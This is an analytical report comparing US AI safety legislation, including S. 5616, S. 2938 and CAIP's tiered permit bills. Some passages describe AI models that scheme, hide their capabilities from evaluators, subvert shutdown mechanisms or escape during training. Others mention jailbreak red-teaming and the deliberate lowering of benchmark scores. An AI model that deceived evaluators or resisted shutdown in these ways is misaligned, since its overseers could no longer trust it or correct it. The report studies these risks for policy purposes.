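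The bill left the method to the office. One possibility is an experiment with two groups of 100 novices, all attempting a harmless task that resembles one step in making a pathogen. If 10 succeed with textbooks and a search engine and 25 succeed with the model, the baseline success rate is 10 per cent and the model has added 15 percentage points.

The result would depend heavily on who took part. Among trained biologists, 80% might succeed without the model and 82% with it, an increase of only two points. The bill referred only to "a person", so the office would have had to decide whether to test novices or experts. It would also have had to decide how large an increase was too large.

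The baseline excluded help from covered models but not from smaller ones. If a free model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations raised the novices' success rate from 10 to 22 per cent, the larger model's measured contribution would shrink from 15 points to three, though its answers would be as dangerous as before. But a developer could not have defended its model by pointing out that a rival's covered model already gave the same help.

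The office would have used standard scoring rubrics to judge whether the developer had sufficient safeguards, so a large increase alone would not have been enough to prohibit a model. A knowledgeable model that reliably refused dangerous requests could have passed. The bill also applied to open-source releases, but it did not tell the office to disregard safeguards that users could remove.

The bill also barred the office from requiring tests for any other kind of risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the bill as a safeguard against both "misuse and misalignment" (MacKenzie, in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*). The text supports only the claim about misuse. A test of hacking ability might have revealed a skill that an uncontrolled model could use, but the office could not have required a test of whether a model would deceive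 its operators or try to escape. The sponsors had not adopted MIRI's main recommendation.

### A 3 × 10^26 model goes through the process

If the bill had become law and the office had written its rules, a company planning to train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations would have had the same duties as a company just above 10^26. A model with 1.5 trillion parameters and about 33 trillion training tokens would require that much compute. Under Jack Clark's assumptions, training it would take about 43 days on 100,000 H100 chips and cost $208 million, before any allowance for failed runs.

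The framework would have required the company to notify the government before starting training. The bill would not have expressly required it to announce the run beforehand, but the company would have had to follow the two sets of standards and report on them. The Secretary of Commerce could have set deadlines for those reports, and a report due early might have revealed the project to the office.

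After finishing the model, the company would have run the take-home test and sent the office the results with written notice that it planned to release the model. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* reported that the test would come before "development", but the bill placed it before deployment.

The office could then have chosen not to review the model. If it did, it would have had 90 days from the date it accepted the notice. The bill set no deadline for accepting a notice, so the office could have delayed the start of the 90 days by repeatedly asking for a more complete one. During the review, officials would have scored the company's results, asked for more material if they needed it, and checked that the company had followed the other rules.

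They would have had to announce the result within five days of finishing, by day 95 at the latest. The under secretary could have prohibited the release only after determining that the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, and would have had to give the company an explanation.

The company could then have challenged the decision in two ways. It could have improved its safeguards and asked for a rereview, which the office would have had to complete within another 90 days and announce within five more. It could also have appealed to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have had 90 days to confirm or change the decision. If the company had sought a rereview before appealing, and every step had taken the maximum time allowed, the process would have lasted 95 + 95 + 90 = 280 days, not counting the time needed to improve the model.

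Training compute is growing about fourfold a year, so the largest new models would use nearly three times as much compute by the end of that period. The executive order of June 2026 asks for a much shorter, voluntary review of 30 days, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

If the company knowingly released the model despite a prohibition, the people responsible could have gone to prison for up to 10 years. Breaking any of the bill's other rules would have carried a fine of up to $1 million a day. A company that ignored those rules for 90 days would have risked $90 million, less than half the cost of training this model. The same maximum would have applied to a start-up that fine-tuned the model and forgot to file a report.

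The bill authorised $50 million for the office, about a quarter of the cost of the hypothetical training run, and Congress would still have had to appropriate the money separately. The office could have hired up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules, which would have let it offer higher salaries, and employed others under the usual rules. The Center for AI Policy described the staff as a team of 50 technical experts, but the bill did not set the total at 50.

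### Was there a "presumption of approval"?

The phrase "ensure a presumption of approval" does not appear in the bill. The sponsors promised in their announcement that the bill would do this, and the Center for AI Policy repeated the phrase in praising the bill as business-friendly.

The April framework and the bill differed in what would happen if the government did nothing. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a company cannot legally market a product without a regulator's explicit approval. The April framework would have created such a system, so a model would have stayed off the market if officials did not act. The bill did not require approval, so a company could have released its model anyway.

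A presumption could also determine how officials decide doubtful cases, for example by requiring strong evidence before they prohibit a release. The bill contained no such rule, so the under secretary could have found the risks "insufficiently mitigated" even if the test results were ambiguous.

The bill resembled an early version of American drug regulation. Salvador recounts that Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1938 after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people. The Act required companies to submit evidence of safety, but gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to deny an unsafe drug. Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad. A short deadline favours the company when the regulator is understaffed, as the new AI office might well have been.

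S. 5616 replaced the licence but still raised a constitutional question. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that restricting a model's release could count as a prior restraint, a government restriction on speech before it takes place. A prohibition under the bill would raise that issue as much as refusing a licence would. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow such restrictions if they include adequate procedures. The bill's deadlines, explanations and appeals would therefore have helped the government's case. Mark and Scher are more concerned that agencies write rules too slowly for AI. The office would have had a year to issue its test and regulations.

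The sponsors compared their review to that of CFIUS, and the timetables match. CFIUS has 45 days for a first review and, if needed, 45 more for an investigation, for a total of 90. But the AI office would have had less power over companies that gave no notice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*, companies usually notify CFIUS voluntarily, in part because clearance protects them from later action, but if they do not, the government can review the deal at any time and may force them to undo it. Under S. 5616, notice was compulsory, but the office could begin a review only after receiving notice, and it could prohibit a model only after a review. A company that never sent notice would have risked fines and a lawsuit from the Attorney General, but the office would have had no express power to prohibit its model.

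A company that sent a notice might have been able to release its model before the office decided. Section 9 barred a release only if the under secretary had already prohibited it, and no other provision expressly required a developer to wait during the 90 days. If a company released a model on day 10 and the office prohibited it on day 60, the company could have shut off access to a model on its own servers, but it could not have recalled copies of published weights.

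The Secretary of Commerce could probably have closed this gap, because the bill allowed regulations on the timing of notices. A rule requiring notice at least 90 days before release would have worked much like a waiting period. A company that broke it would have faced fines but not prison, which the bill reserved for people who knowingly released a model after the government prohibited it.

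## What did the 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill require above 10^26?

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would require developers of models above 10^26 operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and would bar them from releasing a model if they refused. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill on September 29, 2025, two years after publishing their licensing framework. The bill would not itself create a licence, but leaves that question to a plan that the Secretary of Energy would send to Congress.

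The 2023 framework had also proposed a right for individuals to sue. Hawley included a version of this right in a separate bill, the AI LEAD Act, which he introduced the same week with Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat. The bill would treat AI systems as products, so that people could bring claims against developers for harm, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025).

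### A single test for coverage

S. 2938 applies to any AI system trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Unlike Senator Romney's 2024 bill, S. 5616, it does not require that a model be general-purpose or intended for certain sensitive fields, so it would cover a weather-forecasting model trained with that much compute.

This makes coverage easier to determine and would add few models. The bill does not cover models below the threshold, so it would exempt GPT-4, which the senators' own framework had covered. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that other high-risk systems might also stay below the threshold as algorithms improve. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

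The bill unnecessarily complicates its training threshold by defining "computing power" to include the resources used to "train, validate, deploy, and run" models. If running a model counted, a popular model could become covered without changing. At two operations per parameter for each token, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would cross the threshold after handling about 77 trillion tokens for its users. A court would probably reject this reading, because the bill covers a system that "was trained using" the required amount. The bill's treatment of borderline work, such as running one model to write training data for another, is less clear. S. 2938 has no instructions for counting computing power, unlike the Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule.

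The bill defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or "substantially modifies" a covered system. It does not define "substantially", but the word would probably exclude a start-up that fine-tunes an open model on tax law, whereas S. 5616 would have covered it. Someone who cheaply removed a model's safeguards could also argue that the modification was not substantial.

### What developers would have to do

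Developers would have to participate in the programme and, on request, give the Secretary any materials needed to run the programme. The bill's examples are the system's code, training data, weights and "interface engine", along with details of its architecture and training.

Handing over the weights carries its own risk, because anyone who obtains them can run the model. Coyle (2025), in *Review*, a blog post on the bill, objects that nothing would stop the department from sharing developers' information, either on its own initiative or in response to a Freedom of Information Act request. The worry about such requests seems overstated, since the Act already exempts trade secrets. Theft of the weights from a government computer is a more serious danger, and although the bill calls for a "secure" programme, it sets no standards for how the department would store them.

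Nobody could deploy a covered model without meeting both duties. As in S. 5616, deployment includes open-source release but not a company's internal use of its own model. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post giving its author's own views, praises the bill except for its lack of any disclosure requirement before a company trains a model or uses it internally.

The bill's definition of a developer includes someone "taking steps to initiate a training run", so the Secretary could probably demand information about a model long before its release. But companies would not have to announce their training runs, so officials would need to hear about a run from someone else before they could ask about it.

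Under S. 2938, a developer that broke either duty, or the ban on deployment, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update expects this to deter even the largest companies from treating the fines as a cost of doing business, but that depends on what the model earns. A company making $2 million a day from the model could afford the minimum of $365 million a year, although the bill sets no maximum. The same minimum would ruin a small company within days. S. 5616 set $1 million a day as the maximum, which would have allowed a token fine for an honest mistake. S. 2938 does not allow a smaller fine, and it does not specify who would impose the fine or how a developer could contest it.

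### What the programme would test for

The department would have 90 days from enactment to establish its Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The programme would collect data on how likely each model was to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". The bill's definition covers attempts as well as these incidents themselves:

- A loss-of-control scenario, such as a model pursuing goals that its operators did not intend or subverting a shutdown mechanism.
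- Scheming, in which a model deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding its true capabilities and objectives.
- A risk that a foreign adversary, a terrorist organisation or another adversary of the US government will weaponise the model.
- A threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure.
- "A significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".

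MIRI had criticised the Romney group's framework for covering only people's misuse of models. Hawley and Blumenthal made models' own behaviour a central concern, but they defined loss of control very loosely. It includes any case in which a system "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", whether or not this causes harm. Read literally, that would include a chatbot that writes 120 words when its operator set a limit of 100. Almost every model will eventually do something like this, so estimating only the likelihood of loss of control would be useless. The programme would have to grade incidents by severity, which the bill does not expressly require.

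Evaluators cannot measure a model's effect on labour markets in a laboratory. They can check whether it can do an accountant's work, but not how many employers will replace their accountants with it or whether those accountants will find other jobs. The wording is also ambiguous, because "and" could mean that civil liberties, competition and labour markets must all be harmed at once. The sponsors probably did not intend this, since they discussed these harms separately.

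The programme would use red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers. Their tests would have to match or exceed the "jailbreaking" techniques (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) expected in the real world. Where feasible, the programme would include "blind" evaluations, a term the bill does not define, and classified assessments by independent outsiders.

Scheming would be the hardest behaviour to test for. A model that is good at hiding its capabilities may also fool the evaluators, so a test that found no scheming would be weak evidence that the model was honest. This is a good reason to give evaluators more access than ordinary users have. With the weights, they could fine-tune the model to bring out abilities it had not shown, or study its internal workings instead of relying on its answers.

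### No pass mark

The bill would let a company deploy a model whatever the test results, as long as the company took part in the programme and supplied everything the department requested. Suppose the red team found that a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations gave novices a great deal of help in making a pathogen and tried to disable its own shutdown mechanism. The department would send the company a formal report on these risks, and the programme would develop recommendations for containing them. The company could then ignore the recommendations and release the model the next day.

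The bill contains no safety criteria that a model must meet and no approval step before deployment, though some press coverage said otherwise. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that developers could not deploy a model until it met "required safety criteria", and Reason described "testing and approval before deployment". Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) reported more accurately that developers could not deploy until they had complied with the programme's requirements.

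Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", as quoted by Reason. The department could not veto a model because of its test results, but it might be able to delay one. The bill does not explain what participation involves, so officials could claim that a developer had not participated until the tests were finished, and the tests would have no deadline. Officials could also keep requesting more material, and a developer that failed to supply it would be breaking the law.

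S. 5616 gave its office 90 days to review a model and let the developer appeal. Under S. 2938, a developer would probably have to go to court and argue that the requests were not "necessary to carry out the program". This could have the perverse result that a company whose model had failed every test could release it immediately while a company with a harmless model waited its turn.

The bill authorises no funding, which could make such delays more likely. Unless Congress provided money separately, the department would have to pay for red teams and classified testing from its existing budget, though it could use its own supercomputers.

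### The plan for Congress and the nationalisation clause

The lack of a pass mark fits the bill's stated purpose, which is to give Congress test data to base later regulation on. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight, then update it at least once a year. If the department took the full 90 days to set up the programme, the first version could draw on at most nine months of test results.

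The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements suited to the risks found in testing. It would also outline automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and propose any new office or agency needed. Hawley and Blumenthal had already settled on licences and an independent oversight body in 2023, but their 2025 bill reopened both questions and would require the Energy Department to advise on them.

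The most contentious clause concerns artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines as AI that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, can match or exceed human performance at most cognitive tasks, and could modify itself in ways that escape human control. If such AI seemed likely to arise, the programme would have to develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". Reason found this ominous. In its post, MIRI welcomed it as a sign that the senators were taking superintelligence seriously. The clause would require officials to prepare proposals, but the bill gives them no power to carry these out, so it would not let the government take over a company.

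Coyle calls the arrangement a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation, and notes that the bill does not forbid the department to regulate. But federal agencies cannot issue binding rules unless Congress authorizes them to, so the lack of a prohibition is not enough. Regulation is more likely to come the way the sponsors intended, with Congress receiving the plan and passing another law.

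The programme would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The bill sets no end date for the ban on deployment, but the ban would presumably lapse too, since nobody could take part in a programme that no longer existed.

### How it differs from the Romney bill

| | S. 5616 (2024) | S. 2938 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | New office in the Commerce Department | New programme in the Energy Department |
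| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber | Loss of control, scheming, weaponisation, critical infrastructure, civil liberties, competition and labour markets |
| Power to block a release | Office may prohibit a model if it finds the risks insufficiently mitigated | Only if the developer fails to participate or to supply materials |
| Penalties | Fines of up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model | Fines of at least $1 million a day; no prison term |
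| Security standards for developers | Yes, including protection of weights | None |
| Funding authorised | $50 million | None |

The Romney group gave officials a strong power over a short list of risks, while Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 listed many more risks but gave officials very little power to act on them. Both approaches make some sense. To prohibit a model, officials need a test whose results can withstand a challenge, which is easier to design for help with weapons than for scheming. A programme that only gathers evidence can study behaviour that nobody yet knows how to measure well. But S. 2938 would leave the government unable to act even on a clear result, such as a model that reliably helped novices make a biological weapon.

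The longer list may also have a gap. Romney and his colleagues worried that an untrained person could use AI to build a weapon, but the weaponisation clause in S. 2938 names foreign adversaries and foreign terrorist organisations. A lone American with no foreign connections would count only if he was "another adversary of the United States Government".

### Supporters and critics

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the bill "a serious attempt at creating transparency, accountability, and guardrails" in a statement that MacKenzie published in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. Blumenthal went further in the sponsors' announcement, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), saying the programme would give the public information it needed to benefit from AI. The bill offers little support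 for this claim, because the department would report test results to the developers and send its plan to Congress but would not have to publish either.

According to Biometric Update, Daniel Ho of Stanford University has argued that testing before release is important but insufficient, and that the government should also collect reports of harm after release. S. 2938 defines adverse incidents in detail but uses the definition only for testing. A developer whose released model caused an adverse incident would not have to report it unless the Secretary asked.

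Opponents mainly objected that testing would take American companies time and money and so help their foreign rivals. Reason made this argument about both of Hawley's bills, and Axios noted similar warnings from the White House about innovation and competition with China. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* contrasted S. 2938 with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which put innovation and the removal of barriers ahead of safety measures. The delay to companies can't be estimated from the bill's text, which sets neither a waiting period nor a limit on how long testing could take. MIRI's author, by contrast, saw the burden on companies as an advantage, because it would set a precedent for imposing even small burdens on AI development when necessary.

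### Status in December 2026

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and no committee vote has been reported since. Neither Hawley nor Blumenthal belongs to that committee, but Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who does, became a cosponsor in March 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), Blackburn, as a subcommittee chair, might have enough influence to get the bill considered, but opposition from the AI industry could still stop it. The bill tracker Legisletter's page on *S. 2938* listed her as the only cosponsor among the committee's 28 members. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill as "Introduced" on August 3, with no matching bill in the House.

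The sponsors tried again that September, after AI agents had hacked into public websites and systems. They wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Hawley said the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to "firm it up" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). But the Senate majority leader, John Thune, was working on a different AI bill with Amy Klobuchar, and his deputy, John Barrasso, did not think any proposal was ready for a vote.

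Some of the bill's supporters were by then asking for more than it offered. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to let the government set mandatory, enforceable safety standards for advanced AI, and called this a minimum requirement. S. 2938 would not meet that requirement because its programme would only help inform future standards.

At a Senate hearing on September 30, Blumenthal again urged support for the bill, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Hawley, who chaired the hearing, used it mainly to promote a new proposal to make AI companies and users liable for hacking by AI agents. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced the proposal as a bill by the following day, Graham reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

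S. 2938 is very unlikely to become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, because a month remains and no committee is known to have approved it.

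## How did the Center for AI Policy's model bills grade AI systems?

In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) proposed the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a complete model bill for members of Congress to adopt or adapt. It was much stricter than the framework Senator Romney's group published a week later. The bill divided AI systems into four tiers. Developers in the lowest tier would have had no duties, while those in the highest might never have received permission to release their systems. After a year, CAIP replaced the bill with one aimed at a handful of very large developers.

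Four volunteers with no political experience started CAIP in June 2023, according to Jason Green-Lowe, a former product safety lawyer who became its executive director. In its launch post, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, the group said it aimed to build a "stop button for AI" in the US government. The founders expected that governments would have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years, and thought officials could do this only if they had already secured computing resources and understood the risks. This helps explain why the 2024 bill regulated chips and training as well as finished models.

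A new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, would have run the scheme. The company Gladstone AI had proposed an agency of the same name, and the Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) linked the bill to one part of Gladstone's plan. The agency could have paid many of its staff 150 per cent of normal federal salaries. Its senior officials could not own AI stocks, and nobody who had worked at a leading AI company in the previous three years could hold a senior post. These rules would have excluded many of the people who knew most about the models.

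### The four tiers

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Less than 10^24 operations in the final training run | None |
| Medium concern | At least 10^24 operations, but not in a higher tier | Register a training plan and test the model monthly |
| High concern | A capability that could pose major security risks, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Obtain permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment |
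| Extremely high concern | For the agency to define within 12 months | For the agency to set within 30 months |

*RTFB*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's section-by-section review of the bill, quotes a threshold of 10^24, a hundredth of the one in Executive Order 14110. Under Jack Clark's assumptions, a training run of that size would cost about $700,000 in chip time, which a start-up with modest funding could have afforded. CAIP intended the threshold as an initial rule for separating the first two tiers. It described medium-concern systems as having a small chance of acquiring a dangerous capability, for instance because they turned out more powerful than their developers expected.

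High concern depended on capability instead. A system qualified if it had at least one capability that could pose major security risks, or if it was at or very near the frontier and so posed threats that nobody yet fully understood. Under the second test, the best models of any given year could need permits even if no one had found a dangerous ability in them.

Terms like "very near the frontier" are hard to apply during a training run, so the bill added a numerical test. A medium-concern model moved to a higher tier if it scored 80 per cent on any of several listed benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. CAIP combined the two kinds of threshold that Sam Altman had contrasted in 2023, using compute to decide which models needed testing and test scores to decide which of those needed permits.

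A benchmark score is only a proxy for danger. A model can do well on a biology exam without being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, and a developer can raise a score by training on similar questions or lower it by holding the model back. CAIP's bill would have made it a crime to deliberately lower a score to avoid scrutiny. As models improve, more of them will also reach a fixed threshold. The agency would have reviewed the high-concern thresholds by September 1 each year, but the bill required it only to fix those that were inadequate. Mowshowitz thought the agency should also have had to relax any that were no longer necessary.

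CAIP left almost all the rules for the top tier to the agency. In writing them, the agency would have considered whether a system's architecture was fundamentally safe and whether its developer had mathematical proofs that it was "robustly aligned", meaning that it would reliably act as intended. It would also have considered whether the system was inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction, replicate on its own, or speed up science enough to threaten national security. Mowshowitz thought the answer to all of these would be no for any system that belonged in the tier, so the rules would be a ban in practice. He objected that CAIP had not said where the ban would begin. Because of the two deadlines, a company could also have known for up to 18 months that its system was in the top tier without knowing what it had to do to deploy it.

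### Permits, the fast track and the review panels

A developer of a high-concern system needed a separate permit for each of four activities:

- **Hardware.** The permit covered a particular collection of chips, and the owner had to apply again before changing it substantially. Officials would consider cybersecurity, protection against physical theft, and checks on customers.
- **Training.** The permit covered one system and the features listed in the application. The developer had to explain what it expected the model to be able to do, why that was safe, and what it would do if the model surprised it, which could include stopping the run. It also needed a maximum compute budget and protection against the model escaping during training.
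- **Weights.** The permit allowed a company to possess one set of weights. Officials would consider how dangerous those weights were and how well the company controlled access to them.
- **Deployment.** The permit covered the final version of a model and a specific set of users. The developer needed evidence that the model was aligned, a way to monitor it and shut it down, and a plan to stop later modifications from making it more dangerous.

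CAIP's scheme differed most from the Romney group's proposals in requiring a permit before training. Under those proposals, the government would decide only after a company had finished its model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had objected that a model acting on its own could cause harm before then. CAIP's training permit addressed that objection, but it required officials to judge a model that did not yet exist. They would have relied largely on the developer's forecasts, and would have scored applicants partly on their "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities."

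The permits were also narrow. Mowshowitz understood why, but worried that companies would need a series of them for ordinary business. For example, the training permit did not cover new "features", and he pointed out that a broad reading of that word could include a button for clearing the chat history.

Developers of specialised systems could use a fast track that required a form of less than two pages. The bill's examples included self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators. Mowshowitz doubted that image generators were always harmless, and thought that eligibility should depend more on a system's underlying capabilities than on its stated use. Jules Robins, who read the bill at Mowshowitz's request, similarly argued that a powerful model trained for a narrow task, such as predicting supply and demand, might have to learn so much about the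 world that it became broadly capable.

The fast track also became part of a public dispute. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, complained in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* that the agency would govern everything "from weather forecasting to weapons". In a letter to the editor, Green-Lowe replied that the bill explicitly exempted weather models. If Green-Lowe meant the fast track, neither description is quite right, because forecasters would still have had to file a short form, though one much less demanding than a full application.

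Three human officials, chosen at random from a pool of "AI Judges", would have decided each application with help from private technical evaluators. They would have had 60 days, although the bill allowed for the agency having too few staff to meet this deadline. The panel could approve an application, reject it, ask for revisions or attach conditions, such as an outside audit, a limit on compute or compulsory insurance. A rejected developer could appeal to a board, which could consider the case afresh, and then to the courts.

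Mowshowitz thought these appeals guarded against the wrong kind of mistake. Criminal courts give defendants extra chances because they most need to avoid convicting an innocent person. With dangerous AI, he argued, the worse mistake would be to approve a model that should have been stopped, yet only the company had several chances. Removing the appeals, however, would have made the bill harder to defend against a challenge that it was a prior restraint on speech.

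### A 5 × 10^24 model crosses the benchmark line

A start-up training a general-purpose model with 100 billion parameters on 8.3 trillion tokens would need about 5 × 10^24 operations. Under Clark's assumptions, the run would take 72 days on 1,000 H100 chips and cost about $3.5 million. The executive order and the Senate bills would not have covered this model, since its training compute is a twentieth of their threshold.

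Under CAIP's bill, the company would have had to register its plan with the agency before starting, but it would not have needed permission to begin. The plan would have stated who was training the model and where, the most compute they would use, and the model's purpose. It also had to include the model's final benchmark scores, which Mowshowitz found odd because nobody can know them in advance. CAIP presumably wanted predictions.

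On day 30, the model's best score on a listed benchmark is 71 per cent, and training continues. On day 60, after about 4.1 × 10^24 operations, it scores 83 per cent on a listed benchmark. The model is now a high-concern system, so the company must report the result and stop training. The company needs a training permit to continue, and it also needs permits for its chips and for the weights it already has.

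If the company applies that day and the panel uses all of its 60 days, training resumes on day 120 and ends on day 132. The company can then apply for its deployment permit, which covers only the final version of the model. A second 60-day review would end on day 192, so the permits would delay the release by four months even if both panels met their deadlines and approved the first application. Leaving 1,000 chips idle during the first review would cost about $2.9 million at $2 per chip-hour, nearly as much as the training run itself. The company could avoid some of that loss by using the chips for other work.

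The monthly schedule would have worked less well for a richer developer. With 10,000 chips, the same run takes about a week, so it could start and finish between two monthly tests, and the company might learn that it needed a training permit only after training had ended. A rule based on compute, such as a test after every 10^24 operations, would have tested both companies at the same points in training.

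### Liability, prison and emergency powers

The bill let both the government and private individuals sue over harm from AI. Developers faced strict liability, which means a victim does not have to prove carelessness, with an exception for certain honest errors. If several companies contributed to the harm, a victim could recover the full amount from any one of them. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen the model's misbehaviour. Mowshowitz supported liability in principle but thought these terms probably went too far.

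The criminal penalties were heavier than those in the Romney group's bill, which set a maximum of 10 years in prison. Under CAIP's bill, a person who trained a model after the agency had refused a permit, knowingly lied in an application or defied an emergency order could have faced 10 to 25 years in prison. Using or improving a frontier model without ever applying was a misdemeanour, with a sentence of six months to a year. Mowshowitz disliked the incentive this created. If the start-up in the example expected a refusal, its executives would have risked far less by proceeding in secret than by applying and then ignoring the refusal. He also thought that sabotaging a benchmark score, another misdemeanour, should be a felony.

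The President could have declared an AI emergency for up to a year, and only Congress could have extended it. During an emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or "issue a general moratorium on the use or development of frontier AI". *Biden’s AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (The Federalist, 2024) quoted this wording as evidence of authoritarian aims. Chilson said that the head of the agency could also shut down the whole frontier industry for six months on his own authority. Green-Lowe answered that such an order would lapse after two months unless the President approved it. This is a significant correction, although the agency head could still have halted the industry for those two months without the President's approval.

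The case for emergency powers is that a President facing a dangerous AI system would probably act even without them. Mowshowitz saw no good alternative, since Congress could take too long to pass a law. In 2025, Green-Lowe added that officials without a plan might do too little, because they were unsure what the law allowed, or far too much, such as nationalising all advanced AI in response to a minor threat. Neither argument justifies the bill's catch-all clause, which would have let the government take any other lawful action that the agency's head considered necessary.

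### Objections to the 2024 bill

Mowshowitz supported most of the bill's aims, but he thought that 10^24 operations was too low a threshold for medium concern and that, in general, the bill would impose large costs too early. A low threshold would be easier to justify if crossing it brought only registration and monthly testing, which are fairly light duties. But medium-concern developers also had to stop training if a score reached 80 per cent, and a small company would find a long pause much harder to survive than Google would.

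Mowshowitz was more troubled by the scoring of permit applications. CAIP listed what officials should consider but set no pass mark, so a company could spend heavily on a model without knowing what would satisfy the panel. Officials could also consider an applicant's reputation, and Mowshowitz warned that a government could use this to refuse a permit to someone it disliked, giving Elon Musk as a possible example. He recognised that a determined company can comply with the wording of precise rules while ignoring their purpose. Even so, he preferred to make more of the safety conditions firm requirements and leave less to a score.

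The bill treated open models inconsistently. It told officials to weigh the benefits of open source fairly against the risks and not to decide such cases automatically. But a developer that has published a model's weights cannot trace the users, shut the model down, prevent modifications or keep it out of particular countries, and users can train away its alignment. By Mowshowitz's count, an open model would therefore fail five of the eight considerations for deployment. He concluded that releasing the weights of a high-concern model would have to be illegal, and that CAIP should have said so clearly.

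Chilson, on the opposite side of the debate, took a similar view of the bill's effect. He said that open-source projects would have to identify all their users and make sure each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe called this false and pointed out that open-source developers would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to avoid putting them at a disadvantage. The fee exemption would still do little for developers that could not meet the conditions for a permit.

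Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the proposal an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Mowshowitz mainly complained in response that such critics say this about every bill, which does not answer the legal point. As with S. 5616, the deadline and appeals would have helped the government's case, but the open-ended scoring would have hurt it, because American courts are especially suspicious of officials who can refuse permission to publish without clear standards. Duffield was still too certain, since the courts had not settled how far releasing a model counts as speech.

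#### The severability clause

Many laws have a severability clause, which keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part. CAIP's version opened with a warning that even a short interruption in enforcement "could allow for catastrophic harm". It kept the rest of the Act in force unless doing so would be counterproductive for security. If striking out an unconstitutional provision would make the Act ineffective, it directed courts to amend the provision instead.

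Matthew Mittelsteadt, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, said this amounted to declaring AI "too scary to follow the constitution". The text does not support him, because it limited courts to reducing risks "to the maximum extent permitted by the Constitution". Mowshowitz noted that the second part was weaker than a standard clause, since it allowed a court to strike down more of the Act when leaving fragments would do harm. He also defended the third part, but admitted that courts cannot normally rewrite laws. This is its main weakness, because judges generally regard rewriting a statute as the job of Congress and would probably have refused to do it.

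#### The agency's freedom to make rules

Chilson had a stronger argument about how the agency would make rules. If Congress rejects a federal regulation, the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same". CAIP's bill would have treated a new rule as different if it changed one important threshold or consequence by at least 20 per cent. If Congress had rejected a rule with a threshold of 10^24 operations, the agency could have reissued it at 1.2 × 10^24. Mowshowitz called this "shenanigans" and wanted the provision removed.

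The bill also made it easier to tighten rules than to loosen them. A court could set aside a stricter definition only on clear and convincing evidence that doing so would not create major security risks, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. One reader who commented on *RTFB* called this a one-way ratchet. The reader also counted at least 50 measures in the bill that had no precedent in federal law, and argued that if they were all passed at once and the law failed, nobody could tell which measure was to blame. Another reader replied that a bill written for use after a disaster should be designed to work, even if nobody would pass it today.

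### The 2025 version

CAIP published its second bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, on April 29, 2025. According to CAIP's announcement, the bill would exempt any developer that spent less than $1 billion on training, as well as developers of narrow AI with limited uses (Center for AI Policy, 2025). Spending became the main test of coverage, as in some later bills, although parts of the bill's definitions still used 10^26 operations.

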